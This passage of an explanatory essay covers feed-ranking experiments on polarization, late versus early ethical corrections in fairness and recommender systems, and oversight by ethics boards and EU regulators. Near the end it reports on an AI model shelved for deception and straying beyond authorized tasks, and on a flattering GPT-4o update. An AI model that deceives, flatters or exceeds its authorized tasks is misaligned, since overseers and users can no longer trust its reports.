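*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* calls its 1.5 degrees similar to this trial's 2.1, but the 2.1 measures only warmth toward opponents. The 1.5 measures the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward opponents. People seem to have warmed toward opponents about as much as they cooled toward their own party. If so, warmth toward opponents rose by less than one degree.

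This may be partly because participants in the longer trial spent little time with the altered feeds. Half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day, but the extension recorded an average of only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites. Piccardi's participants had agreed to use X daily in a browser, and they averaged 44 minutes. Piccardi's study also excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, so the treatment could affect more of the posts in each feed.

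The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant effect on engagement. But according to The Decoder's account of the published version, participants with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted slightly more often to the posts they did see. X would probably have lost a little engagement by making this change.

### The null results from 2020

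Two much larger experiments, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election, found no effect on polarization. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not significantly change.

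Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether hearing mainly from their own side polarizes people. In a sample of 23,377 Facebook users, they reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% of the feed to 36% for three months. This had no detectable effect on any of their eight main measures of political attitudes.

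Sample size does not explain the difference, because Nyhan and colleagues could have detected a change of 0.019 standard deviations in their participants' affective polarization, which is less than the reduction in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Their estimates for Facebook users in general are less precise. Duration does not explain the difference either, since the trial that lasted only a week had the larger effect on feelings. But that trial surveyed people the day after it ended, and nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted.

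The most likely explanation is that the experiments changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues changed whose posts people saw, which had little effect on tone. Participants saw about 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day, out of roughly 260 posts. Piccardi and colleagues moved down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day, although the median was 22. The chronological feed's effects may have canceled out, because it showed Facebook users fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones.

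The platforms also differ. Posts about politics made up about 7% of the median American Facebook user's feed in 2020, compared with an average of 32% in the feeds of Piccardi's participants. Even a large change to a small part of someone's feed may not matter much, especially if they also watch television and talk to friends about the election.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments may also have come too late to undo the algorithm's earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

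Neither switch affected affective polarization or well-being. But the views of people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 41% of them had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

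Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they turned off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram.

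The main weakness of this explanation is that people had chosen their original feeds. Those who started on the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Adjusting for the measured differences did not change the results.

X's algorithm was not designed to reduce polarization, so this experiment does not test a socially beneficial ranking. It does provide evidence that the timing of a decision can matter, separately from which part of the system it changes. If a company replaces its ranking after ten years, its users still follow accounts they added under the old one. Unless the new system also helps change whom they follow, for example by suggesting other accounts, the old ranking will still have some influence.

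The conclusions of these trials also depend on which outcomes they measure. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only affective polarization, they would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* and the trial by Piccardi and colleagues focused on how supporters of opposing parties feel about each other, so a ranking that did well in either trial could still shift opinions on policy.

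### Retrofits and feeds built for another goal

The extensions in both browser trials modified feeds of posts that the platform had already chosen, largely for predicted engagement. Three of the five rankings in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* partly avoided this limit by adding posts, but only from sources the researchers had selected, and the platform still supplied most of the feed.

These retrofits had measurable effects, which suggests that late surface corrections can be useful. But the trials are only indirect evidence about a system designed for another goal from the start. Such a system could search for constructive posts at the retrieval stage and train its model to predict what people value. In the trials, the platforms' own models kept learning from participants' behavior. This may have reinforced the change, if people clicked on fewer hostile posts because they saw fewer, or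 worked against it, as apparently happened after the sleep reminders.

An experiment on the social network Bluesky comes closer to testing a different design, because outsiders can build complete feeds there. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one favored constructive dialogue and gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often.

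Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users also came to see their networks as more hostile to political opponents. The third feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

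This is good evidence that a feed with another goal can be pleasant to use. It is weaker evidence about polarization, because seeing one's network as hostile is different from feeling hostile oneself. Bluesky's users also lean left. The third feed changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The researchers built only the feeds, not the network, so people still wrote for an audience that mostly used other feeds.

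### Why full adoption might do more

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts larger effects if a platform adopted one of the tested rankings for everyone, partly because the trial's extension could not reach phones, where most people use social media. Users also influence one another. Earlier research found that less polarized people like and share less polarizing posts, so each person's change could improve their friends' feeds. In the trial, most of a participant's friends still had the ordinary ranking.

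The researchers' third reason, the behavior of politicians, journalists and other creators, may be the most important, because creators have little reason to adapt to a small test. If a ranking change reached every user, constructive posts would gain audience at the expense of furious ones. Political parties posted more negative messages after Facebook changed its formula in 2018, so they would plausibly respond to the opposite incentive too.

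All of this is unproven, because the trial compared individuals within a system that otherwise stayed the same. Creators might respond by writing posts that the classifier rates as constructive but that aren't. The team had planned to reward nuance, but dropped that classifier because it mostly measured comment length. If a platform had adopted it, people could have gained readers by writing longer comments.

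Users might also leave for an app with livelier arguments, and those who stayed might get used to the new feed. The team argues that people usually adjust to a ranking change within about three months, so its final survey probably measured the effect after they had adjusted. That is reasonable for the participants' own habits, but it does not cover how creators or competing platforms would respond. A company could learn more by giving the new ranking to everyone in some regions and comparing those regions with others, since friends and local politicians would then experience the change together.

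### Judging a small effect at scale

A reduction of 1.5 degrees in a gap of 40 would make little difference to a single friendship. Reaching many people does not make such a small effect important, since a change too slight to affect anyone's life might still be trivial when everyone experiences it. People usually defend small effects by pointing to the size of platforms such as Facebook, which 231 million people in the United States used every month in 2020.

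A better way to judge the effect is to compare it with other attempts to reduce polarization. A review cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* found that these shifted the thermometer by 5.4 degrees on average. Most were one-time activities, and the review questioned whether their effects last and whether they can reach many people. If such a program reached 100,000 people, it would lower the average among those 231 million by about 0.002 degrees. A ranking change has a smaller effect on each person, but it can reach all of them and keeps working for as long as the platform keeps it.

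A small shift in an average can also matter at the extremes. Suppose polarization among the 231 million follows a bell curve, and everyone becomes 0.027 standard deviations less polarized. The number of people more than two standard deviations above the original average would then fall by about 330,000. That would be valuable if extreme hostility leads to threats or violence. However, the trial did not show that the most hostile people respond like everyone else, and it found no reduction in support for violence. Scholars also disagree about whether disliking the other party weakens people's commitment to democracy.

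A large user base does not reduce the uncertainty in the estimate either. The 95% confidence interval for the thermometer result runs from a reduction of 3.0 degrees to an increase of 0.1, so a platform that adopted the ranking could be helping many people slightly or doing almost nothing for any of them.

If a gain of 0.027 standard deviations is worth having because it reaches millions of people, then a loss of 0.038 in their experience of the platform matters too. The two are not directly comparable, so someone has to decide how much a somewhat less pleasant feed matters compared with slightly warmer feelings between parties. That decision is easier for the ranking that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down, because it did not significantly worsen people's experience. That ranking would be a sensible first candidate for a trial across a whole platform.

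## Correcting a system after it has been built

If late additions like the browser extensions that reordered live feeds often work, the case for building ethics in from the start is somewhat weaker. People who correct a system later also have the advantage of knowing what went wrong.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018) quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and discuss the less famous advice that accompanied it.

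When Facebook's engineers designed the "meaningful social interactions" formula in 2018, they could have picked almost any weights, but nobody knew yet how political parties would respond. By 2020, the company was attached to the number the formula produced. A more careful design process might have predicted some of the harm, but designers can protect only against dangers they think of.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) objects that the dilemma identifies a timing problem without explaining what causes it. The paper argues that the knowledge needed to act is scattered, so no single person has enough of it. If so, waiting is not enough, because the knowledge can stay scattered after launch. In Facebook's case, publishers knew why they had changed their posts and data scientists knew what the reshare weights did, but somebody still had to connect the two.

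*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He advised preferring technologies with a low "control cost", his term for the expense of remedying a mistaken decision. He also recommended keeping alternatives available and avoiding large fixed investments. His counterexamples included nuclear power and large irrigation schemes, which take years to build and depend on specialized infrastructure.

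A feed with an explicit ranking formula looks good by this standard, although users' habits and teams' targets are harder to change than a weight in the formula. Collingridge also thought competition could entrench a technology, because rivals concentrate on improving the same approach and stop looking for others. That seems true of platforms that compete for watch time.

### Whether late fixes cost more

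Software engineers have long believed that an error costs many times more to fix late in a project than early, because other work gets built on top of it. One wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of manuals that someone then has to redo.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the belief that errors cost more to fix the later they are found to the engineer Barry Boehm, who reported the effect in 1976 and popularized it in a 1981 book. Boehm's chart, based on large systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, shows the cost rising about a hundredfold before customers receive the software. Nearly every later citation led back to that book or to related work by Boehm. One report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book was based on real data,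 and four of the others were fictitious examples.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. Developers had logged their working time by the minute and recorded the stages at which each error was introduced and removed.

| Where the error arose | Where the team fixed it | Median time to fix |
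|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements review | 13 minutes |
| Requirements | Tests of single components | 10 minutes |
| Requirements | Tests of combined components | 33 minutes |
| Requirements | Tests of the whole system | 24 minutes |
| Design | Design review | 11 minutes |
| Design | Final tests with users | 14 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant increase in the data was a tripling of fixing time for errors that teams made in planning and fixed while testing single components. Fixing times varied so much that the study could easily have missed a moderate increase, but it is strong evidence against a hundredfold increase in projects like these.

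All 171 teams used the same development process, which is designed to reduce risks early. Two of the researchers work for an organization that promotes this process. The data also cover only the period before delivery. Menzies and colleagues think the old rule may still hold for very large systems, or for decisions about basic architecture. They cite a workshop at which participants from Toshiba and IBM said that fixing an error after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early, although nobody can check the underlying figures.

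Neither Boehm's numbers nor the newer ones apply neatly to ethics. Developers log a defect once they agree that something is wrong, but people may argue for years over whether a feed's treatment of politics is a defect. Many ethical faults are also discovered only after release, and these data stop at release. Hours of labor also don't measure the harm the system does to people before it is fixed.

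Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 50 qualified people a month, and correcting it takes two weeks of work at any stage. If the company finds the fault after a year of use instead of in testing, the repair takes no longer, but 600 people have already lost a chance at a job. This harm, along with entrenchment, is a better reason to consider ethics early than the hundredfold figure.

### Safety as technical debt

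Technical debt is the future work a team takes on when it chooses a quick solution now. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and identifies 31 types of debt in AI systems. These include ethical debt, algorithmic bias, feedback loops and "undeclared consumers", which are other systems that use a model's output without the model's makers knowing. For example, a team might correct the scores in a video feed without realizing that the app's notifications still use the old ones.

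Tukur and colleagues warn that such debts can stay hidden until the system fails or does something unethical. Continuous learning and complicated data pipelines then make the cause harder to trace. The researchers link the debts to 18 safety and security concerns and collect 34 guidelines for dealing with them, such as monitoring a system for changes in its behavior.

The idea of debt is more useful than a single cost curve because debts can grow at different rates. Missing records of where training data came from get harder to reconstruct every year, as employees leave and websites disappear, but a badly chosen weight in a ranking formula may be about as easy to change in its fifth year as in its first. A team with a list of 31 debts still has to work out which of its own are growing before deciding what it can safely postpone.

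### Fairness corrections before, during and after training

Research on fairness allows a more direct comparison of early and late corrections, because engineers have tried both on the same problems. Preprocessing alters the data before training, for instance by removing statistical links between people's race and the other information about them. In-processing adds a fairness requirement to the training itself. Post-processing changes only how the trained model's scores become decisions.

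Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a widely used form of post-processing. One of their criteria, equal opportunity, requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to:

$$P(\text{selected} \mid \text{qualified, group A}) = P(\text{selected} \mid \text{qualified, group B})$$

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a training program. In each group, 500 are qualified, meaning that they would complete it. A model estimates each applicant's probability of completing the program, and the program accepts everyone above 50%. It accepts 80% of the qualified applicants in group A but only 60% of those in group B, perhaps because the model's data on group B is less informative. The program can equalize these acceptance rates by lowering group B's threshold to 35%.

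| Group and threshold | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 150 |
| B, 50% | 300 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 250 |
| B, 35% | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 300 |

The lower threshold admits 100 more qualified people from group B, along with 150 who will not finish. The program now gives qualified people in both groups the same chance of admission, but it makes 50 more wrong decisions overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how wrong decisions affect people. Failing to finish a free course may do little harm, but a loan that someone cannot repay may do a lot.

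A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires the program to accept the same share of unqualified people from each group. The lower threshold violates it, since the program accepts 40% of unqualified people from group B and 10% from group A. In this example, meeting equalized odds with the fewest wrong decisions would help nobody in group B. The program would return group B's threshold to 50% and make some decisions about group A at random, until it accepted only 300 qualified people from that group too.

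Hardt and colleagues think organizations should bear the burden of their poor predictions, because this gives them a reason to collect better information about the group they predict badly. This is a good argument when a lender can afford the research, but in the example, 100 qualified people from group A would also bear part of the burden. Allowing a small gap between the groups can avoid random decisions.

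### A test on 11,000 models

Because post-processing is simple, researchers widely assumed that more sophisticated methods would do better, and many papers reported that theirs did. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested these claims in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* by training 11,000 models on six datasets. Five of the datasets came from a large US census survey, and the tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. For each of these five, they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods.

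"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing. Suppose a new method reaches 82% accuracy with a gap of five percentage points between groups, while post-processing reaches 80% with no gap. The new method may look better only because it started from a stronger model and did not have to close the gap completely.

To remove these advantages, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" every model, setting each group's threshold to whatever gave the most accurate decisions. This showed how good the underlying scores were before any fairness requirement. They then took the most accurate model and post-processed it to meet a range of permitted gaps.

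This one model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others on every dataset and at every size of gap, within the margin of error. It could also save a lot of computing, since one in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was based on.

Early correction still contributed to some of the best results. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a preprocessing or in-processing method. Cruz and Hardt reason that in these cases the fairness method helped by producing more accurate scores, possibly because it used more computing power. Adjusting the thresholds then gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A team that tried only models trained without a fairness method might have missed the best one to adjust.

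Cruz and Hardt studied tables of data, with columns such as age and education, and left images and text for future work. They suggest that post-processing did well because existing algorithms already make nearly the best possible predictions from tables. They took each prediction target as given and did not ask whether equal error rates are the right goal.

Their data included each person's race, which standard post-processing requires. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) examines what happens when this information is unreliable. Suppose the training program has to guess applicants' groups and gets one in five wrong at random. A fifth of group B then faces the higher threshold, and the program accepts 76% of that group's qualified applicants instead of 80%. If the lower threshold would admit 90% of qualified applicants from group A, the wrong guesses raise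 that group's rate from 80% to 82%. The correction therefore reduces the gap between the groups from 20 points to 6. A social media company that doesn't record users' race would have to rely on such guesses or do without this correction.

### When the model has discarded what the correction needs

In some cases late correction fails badly. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs such a case, recast here as a lending decision. Half of all applicants will repay. An applicant's group alone predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time, and credit history alone does so 90% of the time. When the two disagree, group membership is more often right, so a model that gives only yes-or-no answers and minimizes errors will ignore credit history. It accepts everyone from one group and nobody from the other, and it is wrong about 5% of applicants.

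An engineer who tries to correct this model after training has only its answers and the applicants' groups to work with. These contain the same information, so the engineer can't tell good applicants from bad ones within a group. The lender can treat the groups equally only by accepting everyone, rejecting everyone or drawing lots, and each option gets half the decisions wrong. If the engineer had required equal treatment during training, the model would have used credit history and gotten only 10% of the decisions wrong.

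The failure depends on the model's giving yes-or-no answers. A model that accurately estimates probabilities has to use both pieces of information:

| Applicant's group | Credit history | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Favored | Good | 99.4% |
| Favored | Bad | 67.9% |
| Disfavored | Good | 32.1% |
| Disfavored | Bad | 0.6% |

The engineer can now set a threshold of 80% for the favored group and 20% for the other. The lender then accepts exactly the applicants with good credit histories and has an error rate of 10%, the same as with a model trained to be fair. Hardt and colleagues proved that this works in general when the scores are as accurate as the available information allows.

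Woodworth and colleagues give a second example, in which using the model's probabilities does not solve the problem. If engineers restrict the model to very few inputs, it may base even its probabilities on group membership alone, and the corrected model again does no better than chance. They conclude that in general fairness has to be part of training. Their own procedure also uses post-processing, with fresh data, to reduce any remaining discrimination.

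It is unclear how often these failures happen in practice. Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of them in their datasets. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) also suggests that they are uncommon, and gives an example in which the two error rates differed between groups by 24 and 40 percentage points. Removing both gaps completely increased the model's average loss by 0.10, and smaller corrections increased it by less. A team can guard against the lender's problem quite easily by storing a model's probabilities as well as its final decisions.

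### Changing a recommender without retraining it

A recommender's scores can also contain enough information for a useful late correction. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, tested a method called NAILS on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. Editors specify the mix of categories that they want readers as a whole to get. The method then adjusts the model's estimate of how likely each reader is to choose each article:

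$$\text{new score} = \text{old probability} \times \frac{\text{desired share of the category}}{\text{current share of the category}}$$

Suppose opinion pieces have a 3% share and the editors want 6%, while the share of crime stories should stay the same. The score of every opinion piece then doubles. A reader with a 5% chance of choosing an opinion piece and an 8% chance of choosing a crime story now sees the opinion piece first. If the reader's chance of choosing the opinion piece is only 1%, the crime story stays on top. The newspaper can change its overall mix without retraining the model, while still taking account of individual interests.

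Kruse and colleagues compared NAILS with CaliRec, an older method that builds each reader's list one article at a time to match a desired mix. They tried two targets: the mix of articles in the lists that editors had put together, and an equal share for every category. The table shows how far readers' top ten articles were from the target on average, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Desired mix | No correction | NAILS, best setting | CaliRec, best setting |
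|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' mix | 3.80 | 3.42 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares | 4.87 | 3.16 | 0.03 |

CaliRec was much better at giving each reader the desired mix. But NAILS is meant to achieve that mix across all readers together, so a sports fan can still get mostly sports if others get less. When Kruse and colleagues combined everyone's recommendations, NAILS did better than CaliRec on the editors' mix and worse on equal shares.

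Both methods also became better at predicting what people would click when corrected toward the editors' mix, but generally became worse when corrected toward equal shares. The editors may have known something about their readers that the model did not capture, whereas few readers want as many opinion pieces as news reports. A late correction can therefore leave a product no worse by its old standard, or even improve it, if the new goal suits the users. The researchers, some of whom work for the newspaper's publisher, used recorded data, so they do not know how readers would respond over time.

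People outside a company usually cannot see its model's probabilities. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) presents a method that needs only the order of the posts, so that it could run in a browser extension. The method moves credible posts up and, to preserve most of the platform's ranking, applies a penalty for every place that a post moves.

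For example, a feed contains three posts with credibility scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and the user has an 80%, 64% and 51% chance of reaching the first, second and third places. Swapping the first two posts adds 0.11 to the total credibility the user can expect to see, and moves posts by a total of two places. Moving the least credible post to the bottom adds 0.19 and moves posts by a total of four places. The swap is better with a penalty of 0.05 per place, but moving the least credible post to the bottom is better if the penalty is 0.03.

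Bayiz and colleagues tested this on posts from X, estimating credibility from Community Notes and from an automated check against news articles. They compared the results with the best trade-offs possible with access to the platform's original scores. Their method came within 7% of those trade-offs on both credibility and faithfulness to the original ranking.

This suggests that outsiders lose little by not seeing the scores. But the comparison is only with other ways of ordering the same posts, all of which had attracted at least one Community Note, making them quite different from an ordinary feed.

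### Cleaning the data or training the model afterward

Developers of language models can remove harmful text from the training data, or they can train a model on nearly everything and then train it further to behave well. Catapang worries that relying on the later training produces a model that "appears safe while retaining latent ethical failures".

There is good evidence that safeguards against dangerous knowledge are easier to undo when they are added after a model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after filtering out text on certain hazardous biology topics. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. When the researchers tried to train the missing knowledge back in, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added later.

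This is probably because later safety training mostly teaches a model when to withhold what it knows, and further training can reverse this. The difference matters most for models that anyone can download and modify, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can prevent outsiders from retraining it and add other safeguards. Filtering doesn't remove the need for later protection, since even the filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

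Filtering seems to work less well for behavior than for knowledge. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li and colleagues trained small language models on different proportions of toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic language at first, but their internal representation of toxicity was easier to identify and suppress. After this correction, models trained on some toxic text balanced low toxicity and general ability better. Cleaning the data had removed information that the correction could use, much as the yes-or-no model discarded credit history.

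Developers can also add good examples to the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues added documents about AI systems behaving well, and their model's measured rate of misaligned actions fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened this effect but did not erase it, which is a good reason for developers to work on both the early data and the later training. These experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the balance between the two could be different in larger models.

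### What a late correction cannot reach

Adjusting thresholds could not have properly repaired the health algorithm that predicted cost. An auditor who treated future cost as the correct outcome would have found little to repair, because the predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that a test based only on predictions, outcomes and groups cannot distinguish between some situations that people would judge very differently.

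Suppose the hospital had discovered the problem and lowered the threshold for Black patients until equally sick people in both groups had the same chance of a place. More Black patients would have got in, but the hospital would still have chosen among them by expected cost. Someone with five illnesses who rarely saw a doctor would have ranked below someone with two illnesses and large bills. To correct that order, the hospital would need a measure of illness, which it could also use to train a better model.

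Changes to a system's surface have this limit whenever people make them. The same thresholds would have been just as weak if the manufacturer had included them on the first day. A late decision can correct a wrong target, as the replacement index showed, if it changes the target itself.

Later corrections cannot undo some consequences. A better model cannot make up for the years in which patients went without extra care. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to filter the training data for a model they plan to release openly than for one they will keep on their own servers.

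Some of the most valuable early decisions may be those that make later corrections possible, such as keeping older versions of a model, storing its probabilities and showing some items at random. Collingridge accepted that this flexibility has drawbacks, such as giving up some economies of scale. For a recommender, the drawbacks may include risks to privacy if the company has to collect data on users' race or health to correct unequal results.

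## Ethics boards, regulators and courts

Before a company corrects a running system, someone has to decide that the system is unacceptable. That could be an ethics board, an employee, a government agency or a judge. Most of these reviewers get involved after the main design is settled, and they differ greatly in what they can make a company change.

### Review inside companies

Ethics boards meet occasionally to discuss a company's products or plans, and most can only give advice. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and canceled it about a week later, after employees protested against one of its members.

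The board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and reviewed specific products. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools despite the vote. Nine members publicly resigned, and Axon paused the project, apparently in response. Board members can apply this kind of pressure only once, because resigning ends their role on the board.

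Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions only about whether particular posts on Facebook and Instagram stay up. Its broader recommendations are advisory. The board can order Meta to restore a photograph, but not to change the ranking weights that determine how many people see it.

Employees who work on ethics full time see much more of a system. In 2021 Twitter's machine-learning ethics team tested the algorithm that cropped photos for previews, and found that it favored women over men and white people over Black people. The team concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. Twitter acted late, but it largely stopped using the algorithm instead of adjusting its results. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it laid off nearly the whole team.

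Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in such jobs for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. These employees struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organized around product launches, and they could rarely express their concerns in the metrics managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganizations also cut them off from colleagues they needed help from. As a result, they often raised problems at personal risk. Interviews cannot show how common these difficulties are across the industry, but the difficulty with metrics fits what happened at Facebook, where a fix for misinformation had to avoid lowering the "meaningful social interactions" score.

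Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, argue that companies tend to absorb ethics into beliefs they already hold, such as that every problem has a technical solution. An ethics employee who adapts to that belief gets more done, but mostly on problems with technical solutions.

A third arrangement places an ethicist in the development team. In *An embedded ethics approach for AI development*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2020) propose that the ethicist take part in regular meetings from the start. An embedded ethicist can reach parts of the system that a board rarely sees. An ethicist present when engineers chose to predict medical costs could have asked whether cost was a good guide to who needed care. This closeness is also a weakness, because the ethicist shares the team's deadlines and may come to share its view of what is reasonable. There is little evidence that embedded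 ethicists have influence, and much of it comes from people who favor the approach.

The evidence is somewhat better for a review that controls funding. At Stanford University, researchers seeking certain AI grants first had to describe the risks their projects posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel could ask for changes before the funder released any money. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Society Review* that the panel considered 41 proposals in its first year, and that 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced their project's design. These are the researchers' own impressions, and nobody compared them with a group that had no review. Still, the panel reviewed projects early, could say no, and did not work for the people it reviewed, a combination few corporate boards have.

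### A release that a late review stopped

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

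The review of Astra worked even though it came very late, when the model was already trained and had a release date. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's managers had launched a flattering update to GPT-4o despite their testers' doubts. One likely reason for the difference is that Astra failed tests that had a set standard, while the doubts about GPT-4o were based on impressions.

Stopping a release does not repair the model. Engineers can change the training data and reward signals, which addresses the underlying problem, or they can train the model until it passes the tests it failed, which may not remove the deception. The people who set OpenAI's release standard work for the company, and its management could relax the standard when a competitor is ahead.

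### Ethics washing and independent reviewers

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical principles, boards and research that improve a company's image, or help it avoid regulation, without affecting what it builds. Wagner (2018) made an early version of this charge in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, applied the term to the group in a 2019 newspaper article. Metzinger complained that industry dominated the group and that its guidelines had dropped the "red lines" that would have ruled out uses such as autonomous weapons.

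The charge of ethics washing is hard to test, because an ineffective board may be sincere. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that critics went too far by dismissing moral philosophy itself as a corporate trick. People need moral arguments to explain what is wrong with a bad ethics board. A more useful test is whether a reviewer has ever stopped something profitable. By that standard, Axon's board did better in 2019 than in 2022, and OpenAI's review of Astra was real.

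The main argument for independent reviewers is that the company they review cannot dismiss them. Twitter's team found a fault and got it fixed, but it had no protection against a new owner. Designers also tend to judge their work by the measures they designed it to meet. The makers of the health algorithm, for example, defended it as a good predictor of cost.

TikTok's experiments suggest another reason. Bloomberg reported on an internal company review that described a control group of about 10% of users who did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Martin (2026) writes in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have made a difference to him. Companies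 need control groups to find out whether a safeguard works. But medical researchers must get approval from an ethics committee before withholding a treatment they expect to help, and large trials have independent monitors who can end them early. A/B tests on social media rarely have such approval or monitoring.

Independent reviewers are not enough if the company controls what they see or whether a review happens. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

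### The European findings against TikTok and Meta

Regulators can demand documents and impose fines. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the European Commission both powers over the largest online platforms. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains the platforms' two central duties. Article 34 requires a platform to assess how its design, including its recommender system, contributes to serious risks. Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

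In February 2026 the European Commission applied these duties to the design of feeds. Its preliminary findings against TikTok cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalized recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors stay on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok's screen-time tools did not seem to help because users could easily dismiss them. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

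In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the same four features. Later that month, in a separate case, the Commission found that TikTok's accounts for minors were not safe enough.

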